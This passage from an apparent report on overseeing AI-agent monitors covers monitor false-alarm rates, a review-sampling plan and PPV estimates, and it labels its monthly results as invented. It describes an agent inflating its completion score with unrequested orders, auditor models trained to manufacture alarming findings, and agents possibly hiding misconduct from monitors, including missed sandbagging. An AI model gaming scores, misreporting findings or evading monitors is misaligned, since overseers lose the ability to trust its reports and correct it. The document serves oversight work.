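| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with two questions | 9 | 1 | 0 of 9 | 90% |
| Two fixed rules, no language model | 14 | 1 | 0 of 9 | 93% |

Rewording the small monitor's instructions reduced one kind of error only by increasing the other. The more capable model, Gemini, was better at telling cheating from failure, although 14 attempts are too few to say by how much. The PPVs wouldn't apply to a workplace, because about a quarter of these runs involved cheating.

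Even one flagged failure in 35 could produce more false alarms than a real reviewing team can handle. Suppose that about 20,000 sessions a month in the running example, a fifth of the harmless ones, are honest failures. At Gemini's rate, these sessions alone would produce about 570 false alarms. The 95% interval for that rate runs from 1% to 15%, so the number could be from 200 to 3,000. An overseer choosing a monitor should ask separately for its false-positive rate on failed sessions, because tests that use only successful work as the harmless cases could leave out most of the false alarms.

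Kezendirane also tried a trick that neither the rules nor the instructions named. A scripted agent added orders that nobody had asked for and completed them, which raised the share marked complete. Gemini flagged none of 25 such runs, though it usually described the extra work correctly. The small monitor, using its checklist and the plain log, flagged all 25 of these runs and none of 25 similar-looking honest runs. But its explanations were all wrong, because it said each time that the agent had removed orders from the list.

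A reviewer who opened one of those alarms and found no removed orders might well mark it false, even though the agent had inflated its score. The review form should therefore ask whether the agent did anything wrong and whether the monitor's stated reason was correct. Gemini's results also suggest an easy way to look for misses. If a monitor writes a short description of every session, the overseer can search the descriptions of sessions that raised no alarm for actions that nobody has yet classed as misconduct.

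Training can also make an automated overseer report problems that aren't there. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to question other models and uncover hidden behaviours. They first rewarded it either for findings that seemed concerning or for uncovering a behaviour they had planted. Under these rewards, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it hadn't established.

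Training worked better when a judge compared two investigations of the same model and rewarded the better one. Even then, the false-positive rate rose unless the training included models with nothing to hide. In the best version, half the training used such models, and the auditor scored 99.6 on a measure of how well it avoided false positives. It also matched Opus 4.6, a much larger model, on the overall evaluation.

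These auditors interrogate models, whereas most monitors read logs, so the size of the effect may differ. But the cause seems general, because an auditor trained only on guilty cases is never penalized for accusing. Human reviewers could also learn to accuse too readily if their employer praised them for confirmed alarms and never for correctly dismissing one.

### A three-month plan with 400 reviews a month

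The developer in the running example can do 400 reviews a month. The monitor raises 189 high-score alarms, 60 of them true, and 900 low-score alarms, 30 of them true. The overseer doesn't know how many alarms are true and wants to find out while still catching as much misconduct as possible.

Reviewers open all 189 high-score alarms and a random 90 of the low-score ones, so each low-score alarm they open represents ten. Opening 98 high-score and 181 low-score alarms instead would reduce the typical error in the PPV estimate from 1.5 to 1.1 percentage points, but reviewers would then see only about 37 true alarms a month instead of 63.

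Next, senior reviewers read every alarm that a first reviewer confirmed, without seeing the monitor's score or the first reviewer's notes. These reviews matter most for the low-score alarms. If first reviewers wrongly confirm 5% of false alarms, they will confirm about four of the 87 in the sample. Each counts ten times because of its weight, so those four would add about 40 false alarms to the estimated number of true ones, more than the 30 real ones.

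The rest of the 400 goes to silent sessions that a computer picks at random. Before the plan begins, the developer also plants 50 staged cases, and first reviewers confirm 45 of them. The overseer therefore assumes that first reviewers recognise 90% of true alarms.

At the start of the third month, the developer replaces the agent but keeps the monitor. The new agent's sessions set off 159 high-score and 885 low-score alarms. The table shows how the reviews divide over the three months.

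| Reviews | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-score alarms, all opened | 189 | 189 | 159 |
| Low-score alarms, random sample | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Repeat reviews of confirmed alarms | 67 | 67 | 39 |
| Silent sessions, random sample | 54 | 54 | 112 |
| Total | 400 | 400 | 400 |

The results below are invented, but they are typical of what would happen if first reviewers confirmed 90% of true alarms and 5% of false ones, and senior reviewers made no mistakes.

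| Result | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-score alarms confirmed, then upheld | 61, then 55 | 59, then 53 | 34, then 27 |
| Low-score alarms confirmed, then upheld | 6, then 2 | 8, then 4 | 5, then 1 |
| Misses found in silent sessions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimated PPV for the month | 7.7% | 9.5% | 3.9% |
| Estimated PPV for this agent so far | 7.7% | 8.6% | 3.9% |
| 95% range for this agent so far | 6% to 13% | 7% to 12% | 3% to 9% |

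In the first month, senior reviewers upheld 55 high-score alarms and two low-score ones. Each low-score alarm counts ten times, so the weighted total is 75. Dividing by 0.9 to allow for the true alarms that first reviewers rejected gives about 83 true alarms out of 1,089, or 7.7%.

The range comes from applying the Wilson formula to the low-score alarms, the only ones that reviewers sampled. It leaves out the uncertainty about the 90%. A result of 45 out of 50 is compatible with a real rate as low as 79%, which alone would raise the two-month estimate from 8.6% to 9.8%.

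Both corrections made a large difference. Without the repeat reviews, the estimate after two months would have been 13.3%. In the first month, first reviewers confirmed 67 of the 279 alarms they opened, or 24%. A reviewer who relied on memory would probably estimate a similar figure, nearly three times the real PPV of 8.3%.

One month was enough to decide whether to check alarms. At the costs given earlier, checking is worthwhile if more than 1% of alarms are true, and the whole range after the first month was well above 1%.

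### What the new agent does to the record

The estimate for the third month is less than half the previous one. The two ranges overlap, from 7% to 12% for the old agent and from 3% to 9% for the new one, so the PPV estimates alone aren't enough to tell whether anything changed. The high-score alarms give much clearer evidence, because senior reviewers upheld 55, then 53, then 27, and a drop that large would rarely happen by chance. Reviewers opened every high-score alarm, so sampling error can't explain the drop.

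The total number of alarms fell only slightly, from 1,089 to 1,044, because most of them were false and the monitor treats harmless sessions as it did before. An overseer who watched only this total would not have noticed a change.

Pooling all three months would give a PPV of 7.1%, which is wrong for both agents. The overseer starts a new count but can keep some of the old record. The 90% recognition rate probably still applies if the new agent's misconduct is as easy to recognise as the old one's. The old false alarm count is also a useful guide if the monitor and the kind of work stay the same.

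The results would be the same whether the new agent behaved better or misbehaved just as often but hid it from the monitor more successfully, so the overseer might wrongly conclude that it behaves better.

| | Agent misbehaves less | Monitor misses more |
|---|---|---|
| Bad sessions | 50 | 100 |
| True alarms | 45 | 45 |
| False alarms | about 999 | 999 |
| PPV | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Misses | 5 | 55 |
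| Hit rate | 90% | 45% |

Only the silent sessions differ, and a random check of 112 of them has about a 6% chance of including any of the 55 misses. To have a 95% chance of finding one, reviewers would need to open about 5,400 silent sessions, which would take up the whole review budget for more than a year.

Staged sessions are a quicker test. The developer can imitate the new agent's known misconduct in 100 sessions and run the monitor on them. If it flags about 90, the monitor probably still works on those kinds of misconduct. If it flags about 45, the fall in true alarms doesn't show that the new agent misbehaves less.

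Replacing the monitor in the same month would add another possible explanation. The developer can avoid this by changing one thing at a time, or by running the old and new monitors side by side for a month and having reviewers open a random sample of the sessions that only one monitor flagged. Hall and Thompson's rerun gives a reason to do this separately for each kind of misconduct, since the newer monitors caught nearly all the reward hacking but still missed about a fifth of the sandbagging.

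After three months, the overseer has a usable PPV for the old agent, which no longer runs, but only a rough one for its replacement. The new agent's low-score alarms have been right once in 90, which gives a range of 0.2% to 6% for their PPV. This range includes the 1% threshold, so it isn't clear whether these alarms are still worth checking, and the overseer might move some reviews from silent sessions to them in the fourth month.

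The hit rate is almost entirely unknown. Finding no misses in 108 silent sessions during the first two months is compatible with about 2,700 misses a month, which would mean a hit rate of about 3%. The senior reviewers may also overlook the same things as the first reviewers.

### Measuring what the overseers believe

The plan gives the developer an estimate of the PPV, but reviewers may still believe a different figure. Before showing them the month's results, the developer could ask each reviewer, "Out of 100 alarms from this monitor, how many do you think are true?" This takes a minute. Asking separately about high-score and low-score alarms would show whether reviewers were judging all alarms by the suspicious ones they opened most.

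Very few experiments, if any, have asked people who oversee monitors of AI agents how often the alarms are right and compared their answers with the real figure. The closest experiments asked people about an AI adviser's accuracy, or had them judge individual cases of suspected misconduct. Those participants weren't working through a long queue of mostly false alarms from a monitor that might soon be replaced.

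A developer that already keeps a record like this one could run the missing experiment with little extra work. It could show the running record to a random half of its reviewers and ask every reviewer to estimate the monitor's PPV each month, including the month after a new agent arrives. The estimates would show whether seeing the record makes reviewers more accurate, and how long they keep applying the old agent's PPV to the new one.
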